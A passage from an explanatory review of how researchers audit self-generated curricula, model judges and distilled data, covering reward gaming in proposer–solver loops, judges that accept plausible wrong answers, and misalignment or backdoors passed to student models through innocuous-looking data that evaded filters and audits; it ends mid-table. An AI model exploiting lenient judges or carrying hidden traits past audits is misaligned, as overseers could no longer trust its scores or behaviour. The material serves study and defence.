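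The gap gives an earlier warning, and measuring it takes little extra work here because the interpreter has already run the programs. An auditor also needs to know how often the proposer's tasks fail. With a 5 per cent leak, failed tasks make up about 5 per cent of newly admitted tasks if half of the proposed tasks fail, but 31 per cent if nine in ten fail.

A 5 per cent leak is not reliably harmless to validation accuracy either. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps before opening it by 5 per cent. At step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under a strict gate, and most of the gap remained at step 500. Oddly, the leak did more damage when it started later. This may reflect chance variation between runs, which the paper does not measure because it does not repeat them.

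Errors can be more damaging in a self-written curriculum than in a fixed set of questions. When Rahman and colleagues corrupted the labels on a fixed set, some models kept improving with most of the labels wrong. A wrong label there doesn't change which questions come next. In a proposer–solver loop, a bad task joins the pool, and the solver's response to it changes the proposer's reward for writing similar tasks. This feedback may explain why the loop collapsed at a leak of 40 per cent, although the gate was still rejecting most failed tasks.

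All of these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters and from short programs whose output the solver has to predict. They do not show whether a stronger model would write fewer broken programs and so depend less on the gate, or would find ambiguous programs that pass the gate's two runs.

### Valid theorems that taught little

A strict gate keeps out broken tasks but does not ensure a supply of useful ones. Late in the strict-gate run, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the requirement that tasks match the solver's ability. In their run that rewarded correct outputs, progress slowed after about 160 steps, as training relied more on old tasks, and stalled after about 440.

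A proposer can also produce many valid tasks that don't help the solver. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every proof. They began with 3,323 target problems. For each one still unsolved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for the solver to practise on. The proposer received the highest reward for theorems that the solver could prove only occasionally.

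After about 4 million attempts, more than 80 per cent of the proposer's theorems joined many claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the targets. The conclusions of the proposer's theorems had also grown to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving any one of the claims is enough to prove such a theorem, so the proposer could add complexity without adding much mathematics. The solver could prove far more of these theorems than before, and the checker confirmed every proof, but the practice did not help the solver prove more of the targets.

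To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, which is a frozen copy of the original model, lightly trained to give scores in the right format. The Guide scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to the target, and this score multiplies the proposer's reward. A difficult but convoluted theorem therefore gets a low reward. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as long as the targets and used "or" about as often.

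The Guide helped modestly. The version with the Guide had solved more targets at every point in training. Bailey and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating the curves, that it would eventually solve 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent without the Guide. Such estimates varied by 1.1 points when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data.

Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. When the researchers removed both the targets from the proposer's prompt and the Guide, the new theorems gave no improvement on the target problems over ordinary reinforcement learning. The list of targets also gives an auditor a definite standard for judging the tasks, which is whether they help the solver prove theorems that people chose.

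Bailey and colleagues first audited the tasks themselves. They ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, noted their flaws and wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. These instructions can only cover flaws that someone noticed in the trial. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns during training which theorems help. An auditor would have to keep checking that Guide's judgements, because they would change as it learned.

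### Questions with no program to run

Many useful tasks have no interpreter or proof checker to settle the answer. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions about long documents, with one model in three roles. The questioner reads only some of the documents and writes a question with a reference answer. The responder receives all the documents and makes eight attempts to answer the question. The verifier judges whether each attempt means the same as the reference answer.

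The model also writes the reference answer, so the answer may be wrong, and human checking is of limited help. Yang and colleagues note that people scored only 25.1 per cent on a benchmark's longest multiple-choice questions, about the same as guessing.

They try to limit the damage through the questioner's reward, which is highest when half of the attempts succeed and falls steeply on either side. A question that the responder gets right once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.08, whereas the formula in *Absolute Zero* would give it 0.875. A wrong reference answer tends to make nearly all attempts fail, or nearly all succeed if the responder makes the same mistake, so such questions usually get little reward.

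Each role still has a way to do well without improving. The questioner could keep rewording the same question. To discourage this, its prompt includes the three most recent questions that the responder could solve, with an instruction to write something harder. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average test score from 38.2 to 47.2. Without the earlier questions in the prompt, the score reached only 44.3, and question difficulty became erratic.

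The responder could exploit the simple matching rule, which accepts any response that contains the reference answer. A response that named every company in a document would pass if the answer was one of them. Because the responder's reward is the higher of the rule's score and the verifier's score, the verifier can credit a correct paraphrase that the rule missed but can't reject a false match. When Yang and colleagues replaced the rule with a larger outside model, gpt-oss-120b, the average score was again 47.2, so the loose rule did no visible harm in this experiment.

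The verifier gives eight verdicts on each response, and each verdict that matches the majority earns a reward. A verifier that accepted everything would therefore earn the full reward. Yang and colleagues guard against such errors by favouring training cases in which the majority verdict matches the simple rule. Without this safeguard, the average score was 1.5 points lower, which they attribute to the verifier learning from its own mistaken majorities. The safeguard does not help when the rule and the verifier make the same mistake. If both accept a response that lists every company, for example, the case counts as agreement and reinforces the mistake.

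### An answer known by construction

In some games, the right answer is known before the model does anything, so nobody has to work it out afterwards. *Audio-Zero* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game to train models that listen to sound. The game has two similar audio clips that differ, for example, in the order of events or in how often a sound repeats. Three players hear one clip, and a randomly chosen fourth player hears the other. One model plays all four roles and describes what each player hears over two rounds. The same model then compares the descriptions and names the player who heard the different clip.

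The judge earns a reward of 1 for naming the right player and 0 otherwise. The random draw determines the answer, so nobody has to label the clips, and an auditor with a record of the draw can check each of these rewards. Tong and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 pairs of clips from an existing dataset. On MMAR, a test of reasoning about audio, one model's score rose from 41.2 to 49.1 and the other's from 56.2 to 66.2. Both models also improved on the two other tests, so what they learned in the game carried over to ordinary questions about sound.

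Only the judge's reward can be fully checked against the random draw. Separate rules score the descriptions, adding points for words that describe sound and deducting points for repetition and for revealing who the odd listener is. These rules do not compare a description with the clip, so a description that mentions a knock at the door can receive the same score whether or not the clip contains one.

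Every player, including the odd listener, also loses reward for each vote it receives. The odd listener is not told which clip it has, but by the second round it can compare its clip with what the others described. It can then earn more by describing what they heard, which would leave the judge with less evidence.

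## Models that grade their own answers

Open-ended work, such as writing a short story, has no right answer that a game could hide in advance or a program could compute. Developers often have a model grade its own answers to such tasks, or those of a copy, using a standard that people write.

### From a constitution to a rubric

Anthropic popularised this approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method for training a harmless assistant. People wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. The model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better, and these choices trained a reward model. The system still learned what was helpful from human comparisons.

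*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used one language model to both write and score answers, with no separate reward model. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, gave each up to five points using criteria in its instructions, and was trained on pairs of its best- and worst-scoring answers. Every training update therefore changed how the model scored answers as well as how it wrote them.

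Many developers now use rubrics, which list what an answer should contain or avoid and how many points each item is worth. Some have the policy itself apply the rubric, and others use a larger model. The standard can also be very simple. SPELL's verifier, for example, only checked whether two answers meant the same thing.

### A sensible standard, badly applied

Anyone can read a constitution or a rubric, but the judgement happens inside a neural network. Zhou told a model judge to grade strictly, to solve the problem independently if it had no answer key, and to distrust any instructions in the student's work. Those instructions would satisfy most auditors, yet Qwen3-4B, when given them, accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers to school-level mathematics questions before any training.

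Small changes in the instructions can also change the verdicts drastically. When Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B judge computer programs with a strict prompt, it accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10 per cent of the correct ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97 per cent of the correct programs and 92 per cent of the wrong ones. An auditor could guess from the prompts which was more lenient, but not that the judge would be nearly useless with either.

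To find out how a model applies a standard when it grades answers, an auditor has to give it answers whose quality is already known. The model's written explanation of its grades isn't enough, because the same network produces both.

### The hidden-anchor audit

Zhou did this with what he calls a hidden anchor, an answer key that neither the judge nor the training process could see. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B trained for two rounds on questions from GSM8K. In each round it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them. The training algorithm then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and made the accepted ones more likely.

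Zhou kept accuracy low by making the policy return a final answer and a short trace without reasoning first, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

The judge's two kinds of error explain this difference. It passes every correct answer except its false negatives, and it also passes some wrong answers:

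pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the earlier formula for the reward–truth gap, in which false positives widen the gap and false negatives narrow it.

Before training, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate about 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. Zhou gives the error rates after training for only one of the three runs. They were 0.906 and about 0.035, so the gap in that run was about 0.716. The average gap over all three runs was 0.735. Nearly all of the gap comes from wrong answers that the judge accepted. More than two-thirds of it was there before training, so the judge was already poor, and training widened the gap.

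Zhou calls the upper limit on the gap, 1 − accuracy, falsifiable. But it could fail only if it is calculated from accuracy before training and training then makes the policy less accurate. The limit is still useful for deciding where to look for large gaps. When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 0.836, and the gap reached only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy before training was 0.893, and the judge ended up slightly too strict, with a gap of −0.041.

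Since the policy and the judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade answers from before and after training, using a sample of 128 test questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted from the trained model were shorter on average than those it accepted from the untrained model. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

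Training on the judge's verdicts raised the judge's pass rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. A control experiment replaced the verdicts with an exact match to the answer key and kept everything else the same. Accuracy then rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. The gap therefore widened in the first case because of the verdicts, not the training algorithm.

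### What a second model can confirm

Developers often use another model to check a model judge. Zhou gave the policy's answers to judges from other families and to larger judges from the same family. The first two columns of figures below come from one run. The last column shows the share of all answers that each judge would mark correct, calculated from the error rates after training and the true accuracy of 20 per cent.

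| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | All answers passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 57% |

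An auditor who used Gemma to check Qwen would have concluded that the training had worked, because Gemma would also have passed 93 per cent of the answers. Llama's grades would have revealed a problem, but they would still have put accuracy at nearly three times its true value.

After training, the panel of three accepted 55.2 per cent of the wrong answers, hardly better than the 56.8 per cent that Llama accepted alone, so the other two judges caught almost nothing that Llama had missed. Over all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65 per cent. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

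Zhou argues that no ordinary voting rule can stop a panel of judges from accepting plausible wrong answers. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, then so is the panel, under any rule where an extra vote in favour can't turn a pass into a fail. A wrong answer that looks plausible enough to every judge will pass whether the rule requires one vote or all of them.

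The argument assumes that the judges all accept the same plausible-looking answers. Judges with different weaknesses can still catch some of each other's mistakes. On programs from a policy that had not trained against any judge, three judges accepted 26, 45 and 60 per cent of the incorrect programs, while a panel that required all three to agree accepted 16 per cent. The panel helped in this case, although it would have accepted only 7 per cent if the judges' errors had been fully independent.

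Agreement between two models is weak evidence that an answer is correct unless someone has measured how often both accept the same wrong answer. Disagreement is more useful because people can use it to choose which cases to read. A second model can also add evidence if it does something the first did not, such as running the code or working out the answer independently.

### Solving the problem before judging it

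Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer it has to grade. In the sample of 128 questions, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer and to reject the candidate when in doubt. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 per cent, although it could see the candidate throughout.

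This kind of judge has a limit on its false positives. If it reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Accuracy here means the judge's accuracy on questions where the candidate is wrong, and these questions may be harder than average. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the test questions was about 0.93, so the limit is about 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower because two wrong answers often differ. With the recompute instruction, the judge's rate was ten times the limit, so the judge cannot have been solving the problem independently and comparing the results.

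On the ticket question, a judge that works out the price correctly gets 50 and rejects 48. If the judge answers 48 six times in ten, it will accept a candidate of 48 six times in ten, which is exactly the limit. Having the judge solve the problem first therefore gives little protection when the judge is a copy of the policy and reasons in the same way, because the reward then measures only whether the policy's answer matches one other attempt. Zhou's experiment avoided this problem because the judge could reason before answering and the policy could not, which made the judge a far better solver.

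In a programming test, solving each problem before grading helped the more capable judge but not the weaker one. A small policy wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and hidden unit tests checked the program each judge preferred. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, solving first reduced the gap between the judge's pass rate and the real one from 0.378 to 0.227. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

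The remedy also needs an answer that a program can match. Two good summaries of a report are almost never identical, so a judge that accepted only exact matches would reject nearly every summary. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work.

Zhou also took the training reward from a judge that solved each question without seeing the candidate answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but training on this reward left the policy's accuracy essentially flat.

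The order of the steps may not explain the whole improvement. Zhou capped the ordinary judge's reply at 256 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. In a later experiment with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem before grading had 2,048 tokens and could use its reasoning mode. This kind of judge must have had room to reason in the main experiment too, because it committed to the right answer 97 per cent of the time, whereas the same model without reasoning got fewer than a third of the sample right. That room probably explains some of its success. A fairer test would give both kinds of judge the same room to reason.

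### How far the audit's results extend

Zhou, the paper's only author, used policies and judges with at most 14 billion parameters. The main runs also suppressed reasoning, so the gap of 0.74 does not estimate the gap in ordinary use. The programming test is closer to ordinary use, because the policy could reason at length. In that test, choosing the program the judge rated highest out of 16, instead of taking a single program, raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.588 without any training. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

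The effect does not occur in every run, either. When Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Zhou reports that having the judge solve the problem before grading the answer prevented the increase in all three runs that tested it. But one of those runs used the same random seed as a run that had shown no increase without this step, so only the other two are evidence that the step prevents the increase with Gemma.

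A judge that is stricter at the start also gives the policy less to exploit. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers, and the gap between its verdicts and the truth grew less during training than Qwen's did. Measuring this false-positive rate before training is an easy way to spot the riskiest combinations of policy and judge.

### Self-criticism alongside a real result

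Self-grading is less risky when something outside the model determines most of the reward. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on long tasks such as finding objects in a simulated house or buying a product on a simulated shopping site. The model writes a short strategy and tries to carry it out, and the environment then determines whether it succeeded.

Every step of an attempt receives the same reward for the outcome, even if it contributed nothing. To correct for this, the model rereads the attempt and flags any step that neither helped nor followed the strategy. Each flag lowers that step's reward by 0.1. Training doesn't reward the flagging itself, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to flag fewer steps.

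Xue and colleagues tested the flags on a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Success in the simulated house | Success in the simulated shop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy only | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| With self-criticism | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| With more varied strategies | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| With both | 88.6% | 73.4% |

These results are good evidence that self-criticism can help, because the environment measured success independently of the model's opinion. But the benefit varies a lot. In the simulated house, the gains were no larger than the reported variation in the scores. In the shop, self-criticism added nearly 9 points when Xue and colleagues combined it with more varied strategies.

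The group-relative update can magnify the effect of a penalty as small as 0.1. Suppose every attempt in a group succeeds, the model flags one step in ten, and nothing else affects the rewards. Unflagged steps then receive 1 and flagged steps 0.9. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation 0.03, so a flagged step has an advantage of −3 and an unflagged one +0.33. In this case, the model's flags determine the entire update for the group. Auditors should check flags on successful attempts especially carefully, because a mistaken flag has its largest effect there.

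### Checking judges against people

Some researchers check a judge model's decisions against human labels before they rely on it. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate phone apps for tasks such as setting an alarm for nine on weekdays. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers tested this judge on 296 attempts that people had labelled, and it matched the labels on 90 per cent of the English tasks and 89 per cent of the Chinese ones.

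The judge was much more accurate when it received more information. On the English tasks, it was 76 per cent accurate when it saw only the final state of the phone, 85 per cent with the full history of screenshots and actions, and 90 per cent when that history also marked where the agent had touched the screen. Going by the published figures, the best version accepted roughly one in ten failed English attempts and one in sixteen failed Chinese ones, a far smaller share than Zhou's judges accepted.

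These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Beechey and colleagues chose the best of nine versions for each language using the same 296 attempts. They also tested the judge before any agent had trained against it. They eventually want the agent to verify its own results, but they tested a separate model, so the figures do not show that the agent could do this.

*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks two judges in a system that learns to persuade people to donate to charity. The system practises on a simulated user, a second model that is also being trained. One judge classifies each of the simulated user's replies as rational or not, and its verdicts form part of that user's reward so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The other judge, GPT-3.5, determines whether the user has agreed to donate, and the paper uses its verdicts for evaluation.

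People agreed with the rationality judge on 91.8 per cent of 425 replies from 100 dialogues. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.80. Both figures leave out the 4 per cent of replies that the annotators found uncertain. In a separate check of 100 dialogues, people and GPT-3.5 agreed on the final outcome every time. The outcome is much easier to judge, because a user who decides to donate usually says so.

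The checks support using these judges on simulated dialogues, but Liu and colleagues caution that the checks do not show how the system would perform with real users. The rationality judge also relied on a model-generated description of the user's beliefs and intentions. The annotators used the same description, so they could confirm that a reply fitted it but not that a real person would think that way.

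Human labels can go out of date as the policy learns. In principle, an auditor can measure a judge's error rates on a labelled sample and use them to correct its pass rate on new answers:

estimated accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Before training in Zhou's experiment, the Llama judge accepted 75 per cent of correct answers (its true-positive rate) and 48 per cent of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). After training, it would accept about 58.5 per cent of all answers, so the correction formula gives an accuracy of 39 per cent. The true accuracy was 20 per cent. With Gemma as the judge, the formula gives 79 per cent. The correction fails because training against one judge also changed how often the others accept wrong answers. It stays valid only if people label fresh answers from the policy as training proceeds, including enough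 wrong ones to measure the false-positive rate.

### Turning open-ended work into a question with an answer

Developers can ask a judge a question with a definite answer instead of asking how good a summary is. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards. The training environment selects a hidden fact that affects the model's work, and the model then has to infer the fact from that work. The environment can check every guess exactly because it selected the fact.

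This version is a game in which the same model plays all five players. Four of them receive a complete government report, and the fifth, the spy, receives a copy with 20 per cent of the text masked. Each player writes a summary and then votes on which player had the incomplete report. The game resembles the one with audio clips, but here the players do the kind of work that the developers want to improve.

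A vote for the real spy earns 1 and any other vote earns 0, and an auditor can check these rewards just as in the audio game. The rewards for the summaries depend on the votes:

spy's reward = −β × (votes for the spy − average votes per other player)

other player's reward = (β / 4) × (votes for the spy − average votes per other player) − λ × (own votes − average votes per other player)

The constants β and λ set the strength of the two parts. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, one ordinary player gets two, and the other three get none. The four ordinary players then average 0.5 votes. The spy's reward is −2.5, the player with two votes gets −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each, so the rewards add up to zero.

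An auditor can recompute all these numbers, but they still depend on the voters' opinions. The player with two votes loses reward although it had the full report, and nothing in the environment's record shows whether its summary was any worse. Wang and colleagues describe the voting outcomes as fully verifiable, but in their algorithm they label the rewards for the summaries "non-verifiable". The method improves on a judge that nobody has checked by using one that trains on a checkable question, but the signal that trains the writer is still a set of judgements.

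Researchers have to measure how much the votes reveal about quality. Wang and colleagues ran 100 games for summaries and 100 for stories, and had GPT-4o rank the five outputs in each game. Outputs with more votes ranked lower on average. People did not supply these rankings, so this is another case of using one model's judgments to confirm another's.

The human evidence comes from a blind test in which ten doctoral students compared stories written by four versions of Qwen3-4B, using 400 prompts in all. They ranked the version trained with the game above the original model in 80 per cent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85 per cent on the other, and above a version trained with Absolute Zero in 74 and 72 per cent. Each student judged the stories for 40 prompts, and no two students shared a prompt, so the test does not measure how often they would have agreed.

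In the game, the spy gets a higher reward when the other players fail to notice that part of its report is missing, so it gains from inventing plausible details to fill the gap. The same model also writes the ordinary summaries and might invent details there too. This risk deserves a separate check because the main tests of the summaries don't directly count invented facts. They measured overlap with reference summaries and how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries. A person with the full report could count invented facts in a sample.

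Wang and colleagues also compared the game with rubric rewards for story writing. The model trained with the game won 59 and 56 per cent of comparisons against a model trained on rubric scores from Qwen3.5-27B. Against a model trained on rubric scores from GPT-4o, it won 49 and 48 per cent, roughly a tie. The rubric scores cost about $200 with Qwen and $900 with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, as it did in the other automatic tests, it was grading a model trained on its own scores. Human judges would have to compare the stories to show which kind of training produced better ones.

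Multiple choice is a simpler way to get a checkable question. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one and has the model pick between them. A program can check the choice without a judge. The reward is only as good as the original preference, though, so an auditor still has to find out who or what preferred that answer, and why.

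## Traits passed on through model-written data

A person who reads model-written data can catch a wrong sum, a broken task or an invented fact, but training on the data can also change a model in ways that no reader would predict. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained language models on lists of numbers that other models had written. Some of the trained models came to prefer owls, and others began to call for crime and violence. The researchers use the term subliminal learning for when a model acquires a trait from data with no meaningful connection to that trait.

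### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. This copy, the teacher, then continued number sequences such as 285, 574, 384. A filter removed every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy, the student, to imitate the remaining replies, without ever showing it the instruction about owls.

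The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time, and the student more than 60 per cent. Across ten animals and trees, students became much more likely to name their teacher's favourite. Numbers from a teacher without instructions had no such effect, and numbers from a teacher with a different favourite animal often made the student less likely to choose the owl. The preference therefore came from the teacher's trait, not from training on numbers as such. The effect was weaker when students wrote stories or answered multiple-choice questions, and less consistent in open-weight models, where it did not appear for some animals.

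In a more worrying case, the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, which earlier research had found makes a model misbehave far beyond programming. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the teacher's output before training the student on it. The student then answered eight neutral prompts, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world. A model judge rated about 10 per cent of its answers as misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. The same judge graded both groups, so a harsh judge cannot explain the difference.

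Filtering also failed to stop traits from passing through code and written reasoning. Student models picked up preferences for animals and trees from their teachers' short Python programs, even after GPT-4.1 had removed any that seemed to hint at the trait. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school-level mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. About 8 per cent of the resulting student's answers to neutral prompts were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent for the controls.

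### What readers of the data missed

In *Subliminal Learning*, an earlier summary of the work, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report that they read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. The language models they asked to classify the data could not reliably detect the traits either.

They also put the numbers into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on them, and its choice of animal did not change. The model evidently could not infer the preference from the examples, although training on them would have instilled it.

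An auditor who trains a different model on the data and finds nothing wrong could still miss a trait that the intended student would acquire. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not reliably affect a student built on Qwen2.5. Traits passed between different models only in the case of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

### Why a small step changes unrelated behaviour

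Cloud and colleagues prove that imitating a teacher's outputs can pass on its traits in any neural network. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes a small training step that gives it a trait. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any data, its weights move partly in the direction the teacher's weights moved or, in rare cases, at right angles to it.

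The reason fits in one line. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights and J a table of how much each output changes when each weight does. For a squared-error imitation loss, the student's first step is approximately proportional to the average of JᵀJΔ, so

Δ · (student's step) ∝ average of ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is the squared effect of the teacher's change on the outputs that the student imitates, and a square cannot be negative.

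In a simplified example, a teacher and a student model each have two weights, w₁ and w₂, that start at 0. A model's preference for owls is 2w₁ + w₂, and the number it writes is w₁ + 3w₂. Training the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights to 0.2 and 0.1, so it writes 0.5. The student is then trained only on that number. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the student's weights to 0.05 and 0.15, which raises its preference for owls from 0 to 0.25.

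The result doesn't depend on the signs in the formula for the number. If the number is w₁ − 3w₂, the teacher writes −0.1, the student's weights become −0.01 and 0.03, and its liking for owls still rises, though only to 0.01. But if the student is wired differently, so that its liking for owls is 2w₁ − w₂, the first lesson lowers that liking to −0.05. In a real network, the starting weights determine this wiring, which is why the proof requires the teacher and the student to share them.

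The proof covers one sufficiently small training step and gives the step's direction but not its size. The approximation can break down over the thousands of steps in real training, so Cloud and colleagues also tested a small image classifier with a few extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student could then recognise digits without having trained on any, provided that it had started from the teacher's weights or closely matched the teacher's initial behaviour.

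### Systems that train on their own outputs

A system that trains on its own outputs always meets the shared-weights condition. Subliminal learning may therefore affect such systems, but this is an inference, because most of the experiments use supervised distillation, where a student imitates a separate teacher.

If a model were trained to imitate all of its current outputs, with no selection among them, it would not change on average, because the teacher and the student would be identical. A trait can spread from teacher to student only when the two have come to differ. Suppose a developer discovers that a model has learned to cheat on its programming tests, returns to an earlier saved version, and trains it on the later model's successful attempts after removing every visible case of cheating. The earlier version might still acquire the tendency to cheat.

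Cloud and colleagues consider their results especially relevant to training on successful attempts. Their experiment with mathematical reasoning comes close to that practice, since the student learned only from correct solutions. But they had deliberately made the teacher misaligned, so the 8 per cent figure does not estimate what happens in ordinary self-training.

In reinforcement learning with a model judge, the policy writes the text and the judge supplies only scores, so a trait of the judge could reach the policy only through those scores. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report that this can happen with the standard group-relative update, and they describe their result as the first of its kind. The trait's influence on the scores was small, ten to a hundred times smaller than the part that judges had in common. Kim and Choi also examine when the trait fails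 to pass from the judge's scores to the policy's behaviour. This is a single, very recent result, and it does not show how often an ordinary judge passes on a trait that nobody intended.

A liking for owls is a harmless, simple trait, and the researchers acknowledge this limitation in Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested more complex traits. One teacher learned an arbitrary mapping from 50,000 examples, and its student picked up some of this ability from unrelated data. The paper also reports that backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger, can transfer. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone.

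### Three routes and one early warning

If reading the data is not enough, an auditor might try to predict, before training the student, whether it will pick up the trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) found that one such test works almost perfectly in a small network but is unreliable in language models, because traits can reach the student by different routes.

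The test is a score called coverage:

coverage = cos(d₀, û_T)

Here d₀ is the direction of the student's first update, and û_T is the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it learned the trait. In the two-weight example, coverage is 0.71 when the number is w₁ + 3w₂. It is 0.14 when the number is w₁ − 3w₂, and in that case the liking for owls hardly rose. The auditor needs the starting weights, the teacher and the training data, but does not have to train the student.

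Madl first tested coverage on the digit classifier with 54 kinds of random noise. The rank correlation between coverage and the student's accuracy was about 0.95. Madl then chose five new kinds of noise and used coverage to predict the accuracy for each before training any students. The predictions were off by 0.059 on average. One of the five contained only fine detail, and Madl had expected it to transmit little, but coverage predicted an accuracy of 0.815 and the student reached 0.825.

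The second route is through a language model's vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers for that token, so tokens with similar lists tend to have scores that rise and fall together. Madl trained teacher models to favour one token, such as "seven", then trained student models to imitate the teachers' probabilities for every token except that one. The students learned to give "six", "eight" and "nine" higher probabilities, which also raised the probability of "seven".

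The same thing happened with brand names. Madl removed a brand name from the training calculation entirely, yet the student's probability of producing it rose to an average of 0.40 across ten brands, about 2,500 times its starting value. The probability fell to almost zero when Madl edited the name's list of numbers so that it no longer resembled those of its neighbours, but a random edit of the same size had no effect. A profanity filter failed in a similar way because the five banned words tested had enough neighbours that were not banned.

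The trait is less hidden here than in the owl experiment, since someone who saw the probabilities for "six", "eight" and "nine" rising might guess what was missing. The main tests also used random text, and the effect was about a third as large on natural text. Still, the results show that training can pass on a preference for a word even when that word is deleted from the training targets.

A conditional behaviour passed to the student by the third route, through the network's internal computation. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true, then removed words of agreement and correction from the student's training targets. The student still acquired 63 per cent of the teacher's effect. Also removing the neighbours of those words, a step that had almost eliminated the preference for "seven", reduced this only to 59 per cent. The prompts still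 contained users' claims, so this data, unlike the lists of numbers, was related to the trait.

None of the audits that Madl tried gave a usable way to detect or remove this behaviour. Coverage was slightly positive but could not separate safe cases from unsafe ones. A scan of the finished student detected something unusual, but deleting the words it flagged left the behaviour intact. A related experiment planted a backdoor that made the model comply with restricted requests after a secret trigger. An active search for prompts that would bring out this compliance also failed to expose the backdoor. These tests assumed that the auditor did not know what to look for. The first behaviour does show up in a direct test for agreement with false claims, which Madl used to measure it.

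| Trait | Main route | Coverage before training | Word scan after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits, in a small network | Hidden weights | Predicts transfer well | Not applicable |
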